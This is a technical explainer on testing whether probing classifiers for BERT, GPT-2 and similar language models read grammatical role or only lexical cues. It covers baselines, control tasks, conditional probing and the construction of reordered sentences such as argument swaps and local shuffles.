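# Testing whether probing classifiers detect grammar or lexical cues, using reordered sentences

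## What a probe is and why its accuracy is ambiguous

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small supervised model that predicts a linguistic property from the internal activations of a language model. The language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict words, without explicit instruction in grammar. Researchers train probes to find out whether it learned grammar anyway. If a probe can identify the subject of a clause from the activations, they infer that the activations contain that information.

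A probe's high accuracy is ambiguous because words alone often reveal which noun is the subject and which is the object. In "The chef chopped the onion", readers can tell who did the chopping without using grammar. A probe could do well on thousands of such sentences just by learning that people tend to be subjects and vegetables tend to be objects. That shortcut fails on "The onion chopped the chef", which has the same five words with the roles reversed. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, used this pair to argue that researchers should test probes on sentences where the words alone suggest the wrong roles.

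### Building a probe

In "The chef chopped the onion", *chef* is the subject of the verb and *onion* is its object. In English, a noun's position relative to the verb normally determines which of these grammatical roles it has. A dependency tree records such roles for a whole sentence by linking each word to its head, the word it depends on. Here *chopped* is the root of the tree, *chef* and *onion* are connected to it by links labelled "subject" and "object", and each *the* is linked to its noun. Linguists have built treebanks, which are large collections of sentences annotated this way, and probe builders get their labels from them.

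BERT (released by Google in 2018) and GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) are both transformers, the architecture that still underlies most language models. A transformer starts with a static embedding for each word, which is a fixed vector, or long list of numbers, so *onion* begins with the same vector in both example sentences. The model adds information about the word's position, then passes the vector through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the other words (in GPT-2, only from earlier ones). The vector that a layer produces is the word's representation at that layer. This representation is contextual, so after six layers of BERT, the vector for *onion* in the first sentence differs from the one in the second. A probe is supposed to find out whether that difference has anything to do with grammatical role.

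Papadimitriou and colleagues built their probes in a fairly typical way. They ran treebank sentences through BERT and GPT-2 without changing the models, extracted the nouns' vectors at each layer, and took each noun's label from the treebank annotation. For each layer, and for the static embeddings, they trained a separate small neural network with 64 hidden units to tell 864 subjects from 864 objects. Each trained probe takes the vector of a single noun and returns the probability that the noun is a subject. Since the training set has as many subjects as objects, always answering "subject" would be right half the time.

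*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general setup as follows. A model *f* processes a sentence *x* and produces representations *f_l(x)* at layer *l*. A probe *g* is then trained to predict a property *z* from *f_l(x)*, while *f* stays frozen. The probe's accuracy depends on the probe, the model and the datasets used for each, so a score of 88% can't be attributed to the language model alone.

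### What a high score could mean

Researchers usually conclude from a probe's high score that the layer encodes the property. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntactic knowledge in transformers. Of the 147 that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and those that said which layers gave the best results most often named the middle ones. Some of that success rate may reflect journals' preference for positive results. It is also a little suspicious that probing studies report similar success rates for different areas of grammar, because tests of models' behaviour show that they handle some areas clearly better than others.

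Researchers still use probes to study syntax, though less than they did at the method's peak. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect whether a sentence is grammatical on one grammatical phenomenon also worked on others. Memorised vocabulary explains this transfer less easily than it would explain success on a single phenomenon. The sentences might still share some superficial property, which the study also checks for.

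A high score might instead mean that the words themselves predict the label. A probe for grammatical role could guess "subject" for *chef* from the noun alone, because *chef* names a person and people do things. It could also use context, since the contextual vector for *onion* may encode that *chef* and *chopped* appear nearby without encoding their positions. Both strategies rely on lexical cues, which are information from which words are present, regardless of their order.

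Lexical cues can account for much of a probe's accuracy. *Structured but Silent* (2026) gives an example from outside grammar. Its probes used a model's activations to predict what kinds of capability a user's query calls for, with three labels per query. On the main test set, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, got all three labels right 94% of the time. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a query but not their order, got 83%, so most of the probe's accuracy was achievable without a language model. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probe dropped to 60% and the bag-of-words classifier to 39%. The probe clearly used information that the bag-of-words classifier lacked. But its drop of more than 33 points suggests that it had also been relying on the cues, though the misleading queries may simply be harder.

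Probing deeper layers does not remove the influence of individual words either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear classifiers to identify the input word from its vector at each layer. Word identity became harder to decode around the middle of the network, rather than fading steadily with depth, but those layers also had the highest failure rates on tests of lexical influence. A good probe score in the middle layers, where many studies find their best results, therefore does not guarantee that word identity has stopped influencing the result.

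### How often people can do without word order

Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2023), in *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses*, tested how well people can tell subject from object using words alone, a version of the question we can ask about a probe on ordinary text. They took clauses from treebanks and cut each one down to a verb and two nouns, the subject and the object. They removed word endings that could reveal the roles and left out clauses with pronouns, since forms like *he* and *him* also reveal them. Participants saw the verb followed by the two nouns in random order, as in the practice item "chewed bone dog", and picked the noun doing the action.

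In the first four English experiments, with 329 participants after exclusions, average accuracy ranged from 88.0% to 89.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants did worse than chance on only about 5% of the items.

The question "who is doing the action" may be about meaning rather than subjects. To address this concern, Mahowald and colleagues ran two further English experiments in which people built a sentence by placing one word on each side of the verb. Accuracy on nouns was about 86% and 85%. These experiments also reintroduced pronouns. People got 92% of the pronoun items right when the pronouns kept their case, and 84% when each appeared in a neutral form such as "he/him".

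Russian makes a good comparison because its word order is flexible and its nouns carry case endings. With those endings removed, 79 Russian speakers picked the right noun 86.7% of the time. Another 93 built sentences instead and reached 88.0%. The results were thus nearly the same in two languages that mark the subject in quite different ways.

People's errors depended on which nouns were animate. They did best when the subject was animate and the object was not, as in "guys cooked food", and worst when it was the other way round. Clauses with two animate nouns were also hard because either noun could be the subject, as when one of Petrarch and Laura greets the other. Both of these harder cases are rare in text. Of 1,090 English items, 88 had two animate nouns and 48 had an inanimate subject with an animate object.

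Neural networks can do this task too. Mahowald and colleagues gave one the static vectors of the verb and the two nouns, again with the nouns in random order, for 30 languages. Median accuracy was 87%. In some languages the word forms kept their case endings, which helped the network, but accuracy still averaged 82% in the languages without case marking. The network never had access to a sentence, so information about individual words is enough to reach a score that would look respectable in a probing study.

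These figures cover only subjects and objects in simple clauses, which may be unusually easy to tell apart by meaning, so they are little evidence about other relations, such as which noun a relative clause attaches to. Leaving out pronouns also removed about 85% of the English transitive clauses in the original sample. On the other hand, participants saw only three words, while a contextual vector can also draw on the rest of the sentence, which may make the roles easier to identify. The word "map" usually names the thing acted upon, but next to "baffled" and "traveler" it clearly names what did the baffling.

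Suppose the words alone, regardless of their order, reveal a noun's role in 88 of every 100 clauses. A probe that ignores order then scores 88%, while one that uses grammar perfectly scores 100%. The two differ on only twelve clauses, so an average over the whole test set mostly hides the difference. Papadimitriou and colleagues found this effect when probing BERT. They called a noun prototypical when its actual role is the one its meaning leads us to expect, as with *chef* in the first example sentence, and non-prototypical otherwise. Averaged over natural text, their probes looked accurate at every layer, but on non-prototypical nouns they became accurate only in the later layers.

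### Encoding, reading and use

Much of the confusion about probes comes from treating three questions as one: whether the model encodes the property, whether this particular probe detects it, and whether the model uses it.

Taken literally, the claim that a model encodes a property is almost empty. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A sentence *x* carries information *I(z; x)* about a property *z*, and the representations *h* computed from *x* carry information *I(z; h)*. Computation cannot add information about *z* that the sentence lacked, so *I(z; h)* ≤ *I(z; x)*. If different sentences always get different representations, the two quantities are equal. BERT then "encodes" grammatical role in the same sense that the printed sentence does.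 A more informative claim needs a stricter definition of encoding, for example that a simple classifier can extract the property easily.

Even when a probe extracts a property easily, that property may not be prominent in the model's representations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reversed the method by reconstructing a model's representations from known properties. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recover phonetic information, but phonetic features contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

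A probe is a separate model trained after the language model, and it can pick out information that the language model doesn't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer 74% of the time on trials in which the model had just given a wrong one. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover dependency trees from 32 open-weight models, then tested whether each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical counterpart. Across the full benchmark, models with better probe scores did not reliably do better on the grammar test.

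To show that a model uses the information a probe detects, one has to intervene by changing the activations and observing the model's behaviour. Belinkov describes early attempts with mixed results. In one, using a probe to adjust a model's representations improved its handling of subject-verb agreement. In another, removing properties that probes could easily detect did not necessarily harm word prediction much. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for true and false statements. Intervening on the features that best matched the probe's direction was a poor way to change the model's behaviour. Selecting features by how active they were as well as how well they matched changed it nearly three times as often. Some philosophers include use in the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that activations represent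 a property only if, among other conditions, the system uses that information to perform its task.

Accuracy also doesn't show which information the probe reads from a vector. Training rewards a probe for correct labels, however it reaches them. In natural text, a rule based on meaning and a rule based on grammar give the same label for most nouns, so training does little to favour the grammatical rule. The vector for *onion* might record the noun's grammatical role, and the language model might depend on that record, while the probe bases its label on the fact that an onion is a vegetable.

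A reordering test checks whether a probe relies only on which words are present. After training on ordinary sentences, the probe classifies *onion* as subject or object in "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef". The words are identical, so a probe that uses only the words must give the same answer both times and be wrong once. Over a set of such pairs it scores exactly 50%, whether it scored 88% or 99% on natural text. A probe that gets both right must be using something that depends on word order. That could be grammatical role or a position cue such as "the first noun is the subject", and distinguishing the two requires reorderings other than swapping the nouns. A probe that fails may still use more than the words alone, because the swapped sentences are strange and neither the probe nor the language model has been trained on many like them.

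## First step: measure what the words alone predict

Before building reordered sentences, researchers should measure how well a probe could score using lexical cues alone. Without that figure, they will find it hard to tell whether a score of 90% on ordinary text is impressive, or how far it might fall once the cues become misleading. Several baselines can help, but they measure different things, and a probe can do well against some of them while still relying on lexical cues.

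### Why a probe picks up lexical cues

Suppose one part of a noun's vector records its grammatical role and another part records whether the noun names a person. If most subjects in the training sentences are people, using both parts can reduce the probe's error. Training is then likely to give weight to both, especially if the record of grammatical role is weak or noisy.

One might expect the probe to ignore the lexical cue if the vector recorded the role perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this need not happen. Their result covers linear probes for a property with two values. They assume that training maximises the probe's margin, which is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. (Ordinary logistic regression approaches the same solution when a linear boundary can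 separate the labels and training runs long enough.) They make three main assumptions:

- The representation is fixed and splits cleanly into two parts, *z* = [*z_m*, *z_p*]. The features in *z_p* change when the property changes, and those in *z_m* belong to something else.
- A linear boundary based on *z_p* alone classifies every training example correctly.
- Among the training examples nearest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only *z_p*, a linear boundary based on *z_m* also separates the labels.

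If the vectors are also centred on zero, the trained probe has the form *c(z)* = *w_p*·*z_p* + *w_m*·*z_m*, with *w_m* ≠ 0, so it uses the irrelevant features even though they add nothing to its accuracy on the training data.

An example with two numbers shows why. Let *z_p* record a noun's role and *z_m* record how much the noun resembles a typical subject, and let *y* be 1 for subjects and −1 for objects. Suppose the examples nearest the clean probe's boundary have *y·z_p* = 1. Tilting the probe's weights slightly, from (1, 0) to (cos ε, sin ε), changes those examples' distance from the boundary to roughly 1 + ε(*y·z_m*) − ε²/2. By the third assumption, *y·z_m* is positive for them, so a small enough tilt increases their distance. It also leaves the other examples more than 1 from the boundary. The tilted probe has a larger margin, so training favors it.

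The third assumption is the most likely to fail for grammatical role, because some of the nearest examples may be non-prototypical nouns, for which the lexical cue predicts the wrong role. The lemma also shows only that the weight on the cue is not zero, not how large it is.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in a simulation in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that it can be very large. They gave a linear classifier 300 input features. One always matched the label, another was a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time, and the rest were random noise. The classifier got all 1,000 training examples right. On new examples, it was about 90% accurate when the shortcut matched the label, but only about 30% accurate when the shortcut did not. It had fitted the training examples where the shortcut was wrong largely by memorising their noise.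 Puli and colleagues had given the shortcut ten times the scale of the reliable feature, so the result carries over to probes only if lexical cues are similarly prominent in the vectors. That is most plausible in early layers, where probes can easily identify the word.

A correlated feature can make a probe look successful even when the representation does not encode the property. Kumar and colleagues point out that the probe's accuracy can then be as high as the share of examples in which the feature and the property agree. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes for other kinds of concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only correlate with the concept.

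### A probe on static embeddings

The simplest baseline is the same kind of probe, trained on static embeddings of the same nouns. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the noun itself. Papadimitriou and colleagues used such a probe to decide which nouns to call prototypical.

This baseline's score depends on the task. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, trained linear probes on seven language models and on GloVe, a widely used set of static embeddings. They scored the probes with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights every label equally. For recognising names of people, places and organisations, GloVe scored 43.4, within the language models' range of 41.5 to 48.8. For part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, GloVe scored only 26.5, while the language models scored between 63.5 and 80.2. A score in the forties would therefore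 be close to the baseline for names but well above it for part-of-speech tagging.

A bag-of-words classifier is a fairer baseline than the static embedding of a single noun, which usually understates what lexical cues can predict because it leaves out the rest of the sentence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) includes such a baseline for probes that sort text into six levels of cognitive difficulty. A classifier using weighted word counts got 73% right, compared with 90% for the probes and 16.7% for guessing.

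*Structured but Silent* compared its probes with an n-gram classifier, which uses short runs of adjacent words, and with a classifier based on sentence embeddings. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B was 79% accurate on the label that each misleading query targeted, while these baselines were about 62% accurate. N-grams include some word order, so a probe that only matched the n-gram classifier might still be using more than lexical cues. Probes that recover whole dependency trees also need a baseline that ignores words altogether, such as linking each word to its neighbour.

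### What the average hides

An invented example shows why a comparison of overall scores is not enough. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 nouns, of which 850 are prototypical. A probe that reads only the words gets all of the prototypical nouns right and all of the others wrong, so it scores 85%. Three other probes could share a higher average and still behave very differently:

| Invented probe | 850 prototypical nouns | 150 non-prototypical nouns | All 1,000 nouns |
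|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the words | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Probe A | 95% | 60% | 89.75% |
| Probe B | 89.75% | 89.75% | 89.75% |
| Probe C | 100% | 31.7% | 89.75% |

Probe B does not depend on prototypicality, while probe C gets most of the non-prototypical nouns wrong. Their averages agree because a one-point change on the non-prototypical nouns moves the overall score by only 0.15 points.

Probe A beats the words-only probe by only 4.75 points overall, because it gains 60 points on the smaller group but loses 5 points on the larger one (0.15 × 60 − 0.85 × 5 = 4.75). Reporting the two groups separately shows this difference, and the only extra work is sorting the nouns.

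Kumar and colleagues propose a score for the same purpose. They divide the probe's accuracy on the minority group, where the usual correlation fails, by a clean probe's accuracy on that group. The spuriousness score is how far this ratio is from 1. If a clean probe got 90% of the non-prototypical nouns right, probe A's score would be 1 − 60/90, or about 0.33.

To keep a probe from relying on a correlated feature, researchers train it on examples that all have the same value of that feature. For grammatical role, they could train only on animate nouns, so that animacy would no longer predict the label. Subtler cues would remain, since some animate nouns are more likely to be subjects than others.

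### Control tasks

A sufficiently flexible probe can memorise which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this ability. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word type (each distinct word, however often it occurs) one random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. If *onion* happened to draw "adverb", the correct answer for *onion* was always "adverb". Knowing grammar does not help here. The probe has to identify the word and recall its tag, so it can do no better than chance on words missing from its training data. They then defined

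selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They also built a control task for finding each word's head in the dependency tree. In this version, each word type always attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word, again chosen at random. They ran both tasks on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates BERT, with these results in percent:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
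|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Finding the head | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Finding the head | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On part of speech, the large multilayer probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real task but by more than 21 points on the control task. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. For finding heads, the multilayer probe was more accurate than the bilinear one, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix. It also learned random attachments slightly better than real ones.

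Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score slightly higher because word identity is easier to read from it.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) ran control tasks on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. For inflection, such as plural or past tense, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1, and linear probes were on average more selective than multilayer ones. For a word's base form (*walk* for *walked*), selectivity stayed near zero, even though accuracy was 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers. This is hard to avoid because a word almost always determines its base form, so the real task is also nearly a memorisation task.

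High selectivity does not show that a probe for grammatical role detects grammar rather than lexical cues. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a standard check, and takes a high value to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But a control task measures how easily a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and the rule "people are subjects" is not arbitrary. Words for people tend to have similar static embeddings, so a linear probe can learn this rule without memorising individual words. Such a probe would do poorly on the control task and well on the real one, so its selectivity would be high even though it used only the words.

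Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains labels by prompting the language model instead of training a classifier on its vectors. The method scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although other evidence in the study had suggested that it was highly selective. The study therefore questioned whether random labels isolate the probe's own contribution. The probe can recall a word's random tag only if the representation identifies the word, so the control score also depends on the representation.

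A control task also needs to match the cue that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict which ones would let the model recover the answer. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better than the second control. Control labels based on word types do not address position cues, so a researcher worried about those cues when probing for grammatical role could build similar controls from the order of the nouns.

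### Conditional probing

Researchers often subtract a static-embedding baseline from a probe's score and attribute the difference to context. This can mislead when the baseline and the probe do well on different words. For example, a representation might encode a word's part of speech only when it differs from the word's usual one. Since words usually appear as their most common part of speech, a probe on this representation would score below the static baseline. The subtraction would suggest that the representation adds nothing, although it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. Probe A in the invented example has a milder version of this problem, because its losses on prototypical nouns hide part of its gain on the others.

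Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. Let *B* be the static embedding, *φ(X)* the contextual representation and **0** a vector of zeros. The conditional probing score is

Perf([*B*; *φ(X)*]) − Perf([*B*; **0**]),

where Perf is a probe's performance and the brackets mean that the probe receives the two vectors joined end to end. The first probe can already read everything in *B*, so *φ(X)* needs to supply only what is missing.

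If performance means negative log loss, the score estimates conditional V-information, *H_V(Y | B)* − *H_V(Y | B, φ(X))*. *Y* is the label, *V* is a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, and *H_V* is the lowest average log loss that any probe in the family can achieve. Unlike mutual information, which allows unlimited computation, V-information depends on what the probes in *V* can extract. A network can therefore increase it by making a property easier for these probes to extract.

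The choice of method affects conclusions about layers. With simple subtraction, usable part-of-speech information in ELMo fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT from Facebook, simple subtraction made part-of-speech information appear to decay in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that most of what faded was already available in the static embeddings, while information from context persisted. For dependency labels such as "subject", conditioning also narrowed the differences between layers, though less so in ELMo, where the drop shrank from 0.18 to 0.13 bits.

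As a test of grammar, conditional probing has the weakness that it counts everything missing from *B* as a contribution from context. If *B* contains only the embedding of *onion*, that contribution includes any lexical cues in *φ(X)* from the rest of the sentence. Adding the sum of all the sentence's static embeddings to *B* would make the test stricter, because the sum covers the other words but not their order. Even then, the remaining difference might come from a position cue. Conditional probing also measures what the representation could add to *B*, which may not be what an ordinary probe trained on the representation alone uses.

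### Test words the probe has not seen

A more direct check for memorisation is to test the probe on words that were not in its training data. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) splits the training sentences randomly into two halves and trains the probe on only one. "Seen" words occur only in that half, and "unseen" words occur only in the other. The two groups should be equally rare, so a gap in accuracy between them points to memorisation. Picking out the new words in an ordinary test set would give a poorer comparison, because those words are mostly rare and may be harder for other reasons.

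The study applied this to part-of-speech probes on a Czech-to-English translation model. With static embeddings, a linear probe trained on 50 sentences was 98.5% accurate on seen words and 74.3% accurate on unseen ones. Training on 30,000 sentences reduced the gap to about 5 points. With contextual vectors, a linear probe trained on 30,000 sentences showed no gap, but a multilayer probe still showed a gap of 1.6 points.

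This method provides little information about common words, because few of them occur only in the unused half. A word that occurs in *n* training sentences has roughly a (1/2)^*n* chance of doing so, which is about one in a thousand when *n* is ten.

Different forms of a word can also end up in both the training and test sets. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that "dog" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space may count as separate items, and repeats its analysis with all forms of a word grouped together. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that when training and test items do not overlap, memorising a control task's random labels for the training items does not help on the test set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes models for letter counts, uses a split without overlap instead of control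 tasks.

In standard probing datasets, many test items also appear in the training data. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe labels a stretch of text or the relation between two stretches. It counted the test items that appeared in the training data with only one label, which a probe could answer correctly from memory. These made up 90% to 98% of test items in three part-of-speech datasets. For naming the dependency relation between two words, they made up 38% in one treebank and 62% in another.

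They then removed these items and compared BERT and RoBERTa with copies that had random, untrained weights. On the treebank with 62% overlap, the accuracy of a linear probe for dependency relations fell by a relative 9% with BERT, to 78.6%, and by a relative 36% with the untrained copy, to 33.6%. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the untrained networks lost more than the trained ones. Repetition thus seems to explain much of why untrained networks had looked competitive in earlier probing work.

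One exception that matters for syntax was the task of deciding whether two words had a dependency link at all. Even after filtering, a linear probe on the same treebank scored 64.5% with BERT and 63.1% with the untrained copy. A probe with a hidden layer showed a somewhat larger gap, at 86.7% and 80.1%.

Lexical cues remain even when none of the test words appear in the training data. A probe that was never trained on *shallot* may still classify it as an object because its embedding resembles that of *onion*. The probe has then generalised from the meaning of the words, and testing on unseen words cannot distinguish this from using grammar.

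Testing on new topics has the same limitation. Waldis and colleagues automatically labelled the grammar of 25,492 arguments about eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy, and tested probes on either the training topics or new ones. Moving to new topics lowered average macro F1 by 0.5 points for part of speech and 1.2 for dependency relations, compared with 11.0 for detecting which side an argument took. Unseen words were harder for the probes than new topics. Within the training topics, part-of-speech scores on unseen words were 15.8 points below those on the full test set, averaged over five models.

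For dependency relations, the corresponding drop was only 1.9 points, but an "unseen" item there is a new pair of words, and one of them may be as familiar as *of*. The small effect of changing topics is not very reassuring either. New topics bring new vocabulary, but words for people still tend to be subjects, whether the text is about guns or reactors.

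## Second step: build the reordered sentences and decide their labels

To test whether a particular probe relies on the words, which a baseline can't show, researchers keep the words and change their order. They then have to work out the correct label for each new sentence, which is often harder than the reordering.

### What happens to the correct label

An argument swap exchanges the subject and object of a clause, so it reverses both labels. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pairs "the lawyer saved the author" with "the author saved the lawyer". These sentences are reversible, meaning each noun is equally plausible in either role. The swapped version is therefore as plausible as the original, but its words don't conflict with the grammar as they do in "The onion chopped the chef".

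Changing a sentence's construction can move the nouns without changing their roles. In "The onion, the chef chopped", the onion comes first but is still the object. In the passive "the author was saved by the lawyer", the lawyer still does the saving, so the labels should stay the same for a probe of who did what. But the grammatical subject is now *author*, and *lawyer* is neither subject nor object. Researchers therefore need to decide whether they are probing for who did what or for grammatical role before they choose their constructions.

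A full shuffle may leave no correct label at all. *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) describes randomly shuffled sentences as bags of words whose original structure is irretrievable. Occasionally a shuffle also produces a new, readable sentence. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The earth revolves around the sun" becoming "The sun revolves around the earth". Under the original labels, a probe that read the new sentence correctly would be marked wrong. This is not rare in short sentences. "The chef chopped the onion" has 60 distinct orders, ignoring the capital letter, and at least four are readable: the original, the version with "chef" and "onion" swapped, and an object-first version of each.

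A shuffle that follows a fixed rule can be reversed by another fixed rule, as *Anything Goes?* (2025) points out, so a model that has learned the rule could recover the roles. Jia and colleagues trained models on reordered text and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With a fixed shuffle, perplexity was 58% higher than on ordinary English for GPT-2, but only 17% higher for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. With a random shuffle, the increases were 84% and 39%. Larger models thus seem better at learning the rule when they train on it. For a model without that training, the original labels are only a convention.

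### Which cues survive

Word identity survives all of these reorderings, though a passive adds words such as *was* and *by*. The other cues depend on the method:

| Reordering | Correct roles | Neighbouring word pairs | Rough position | Phrase boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument swap | Reversed | Kept, except beside the two nouns | Exchanged for the nouns, kept for other words | Kept |
| Object moved to the front | Kept | Mostly kept | Changed for the nouns | Kept |
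| Local shuffle | Often undefined | Mostly broken | Kept | Mostly broken |
| n-gram shuffle | Vary by sentence | Kept inside each block | Lost | Kept only inside a block |
| Phrase swap | Vary by sentence | Kept inside phrases | Changed for the two phrases | Kept |
| Full reversal | Recoverable by rule | Kept, but backwards | Mirrored | Kept |
| Full shuffle | Usually undefined | Mostly broken | Lost | Mostly broken |

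Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, ran an automatic parser on scrambled sentences and checked how many of the original dependency links it still found. They scored the match with F1, which is 1 when the two sets of links are identical. On short spoken sentences, the score was 0.48 after reversing everything beyond a random point, 0.36 after shuffling within windows of three words, and 0.18 after a full shuffle. The ranking is plausible, but the parser is itself a trained neural network and may have predicted some links from the words rather than from structure that survived.

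### Swapping the arguments

The procedure for an argument swap is short:

1. Search a treebank for verbs whose subject and object are both nouns.
2. Discard clauses that a swap would break. Papadimitriou and colleagues, for example, required the two nouns to match in number and excluded parts of compounds and names.
3. Exchange the two nouns and reverse their labels.
4. Run the original and the swapped sentence through the language model, and compare the probe's answers for the same noun in each.

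Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the nouns and left their modifiers in place, so "A girl raises her hand" became "A hand raises her girl". Swapping the whole noun phrases would instead give "Her hand raises a girl", which keeps each noun with its own modifiers but moves more words.

### What a swap can and cannot separate

The table shows which noun each of three imaginary probes labels as the subject; each probe labels the other noun as the object. The first probe uses only the words and always labels "chef" as the subject. The second uses only position and labels the first noun as the subject. The third labels each noun by its actual role.

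| Sentence | Correct subject | Words only | Position only | Actual role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chef chopped the onion | chef | chef (right) | chef (right) | chef (right) |
| The onion chopped the chef | onion | chef (wrong) | onion (right) | onion (right) |
| The onion, the chef chopped | chef | chef (right) | onion (wrong) | chef (right) |
| The chef, the onion chopped | onion | chef (wrong) | chef (wrong) | onion (right) |
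| chopped the the onion chef | none | chef | onion | no role to read |

The first two sentences can reveal a words-only probe, but they can't distinguish a position-only probe from a role probe because the first noun is the subject in both. The two object-first sentences can, since the position-only probe mislabels both and the role probe labels both correctly. Over the first four sentences, the words-only and position-only probes each score 50%, and the role probe scores 100%.

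A scrambled sentence has no correct labels. If a researcher scored it against the original labels, the words-only probe would match them, but the role probe could output anything. A high score on scrambled sentences is therefore evidence that a probe uses lexical cues.

A probe could still label all four readable sentences correctly by using a slightly better position rule, that the last noun before the verb is the subject. Researchers can test for this by putting another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The chef beside the stove chopped the onion". The comma in the object-first sentences is also a cue, since a probe could learn to reverse its answer whenever a comma follows the first noun.

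Denning and colleagues describe a similar shortcut for deciding whether two sentences assign the same roles. If the nouns appear in opposite orders and only one sentence contains *by*, the roles are the same. To defeat such shortcuts, they wrote sentences about one person giving something to another in 12 constructions, including actives, passives and clefts, such as "It was the milk that the man gave the woman". They wrote each construction with both assignments of giver and recipient, which made 24 sentences per set and 1,200 across 50 sets.

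Clefts such as "It was the onion that the chef chopped" are a useful source of object-first sentences because they sound more natural than "The onion, the chef chopped". However, a treebank may label *that* as the object instead of *onion*, so researchers may have to label the noun themselves.

One can also generate new constructions automatically. In *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021) rotated parts of the dependency tree around its root, which moves whole clauses, as in "That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her". They wanted corrupted sentences, so they filtered out any that the rotation had left intact. A test that needs the original roles to survive would keep those sentences instead.

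### Local shuffles

A local shuffle moves each word only a few places. It mostly keeps one noun early in the sentence and the other late, but breaks up the grammar between them. Researchers can use it to check whether rough position is enough for a probe to succeed.

Two common methods of reordering a sentence limit how far each word can move. Papadimitriou and colleagues let no word move more than two places. Kallini and colleagues cut each sentence into windows of three, five or ten tokens and reordered the tokens inside each window. A word in a window of three can also move at most two places, but it can't leave its window.

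This difference matters for short clauses. With windows of three, "The chef chopped the onion" splits into "The chef chopped" and "the onion", so *chef* always stays ahead of *onion*. With only the two-place limit, one possible result is "The the onion chef chopped", which reverses the nouns. Nouns that start at least four places apart cannot switch order, so researchers who want to preserve noun order should check how far apart the nouns are.

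Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, control the amount of shuffling with a single number, θ. They draw an order π with probability

*P*(π) = e^(−θ·*d*(π)) / *Z*,

where *d*(π) is the smallest number of swaps between adjacent words that restores the original, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large positive θ nearly always gives the original order, and smaller positive values give local shuffles. At θ = 0 every order is equally likely, and a large negative θ gives a full reversal.

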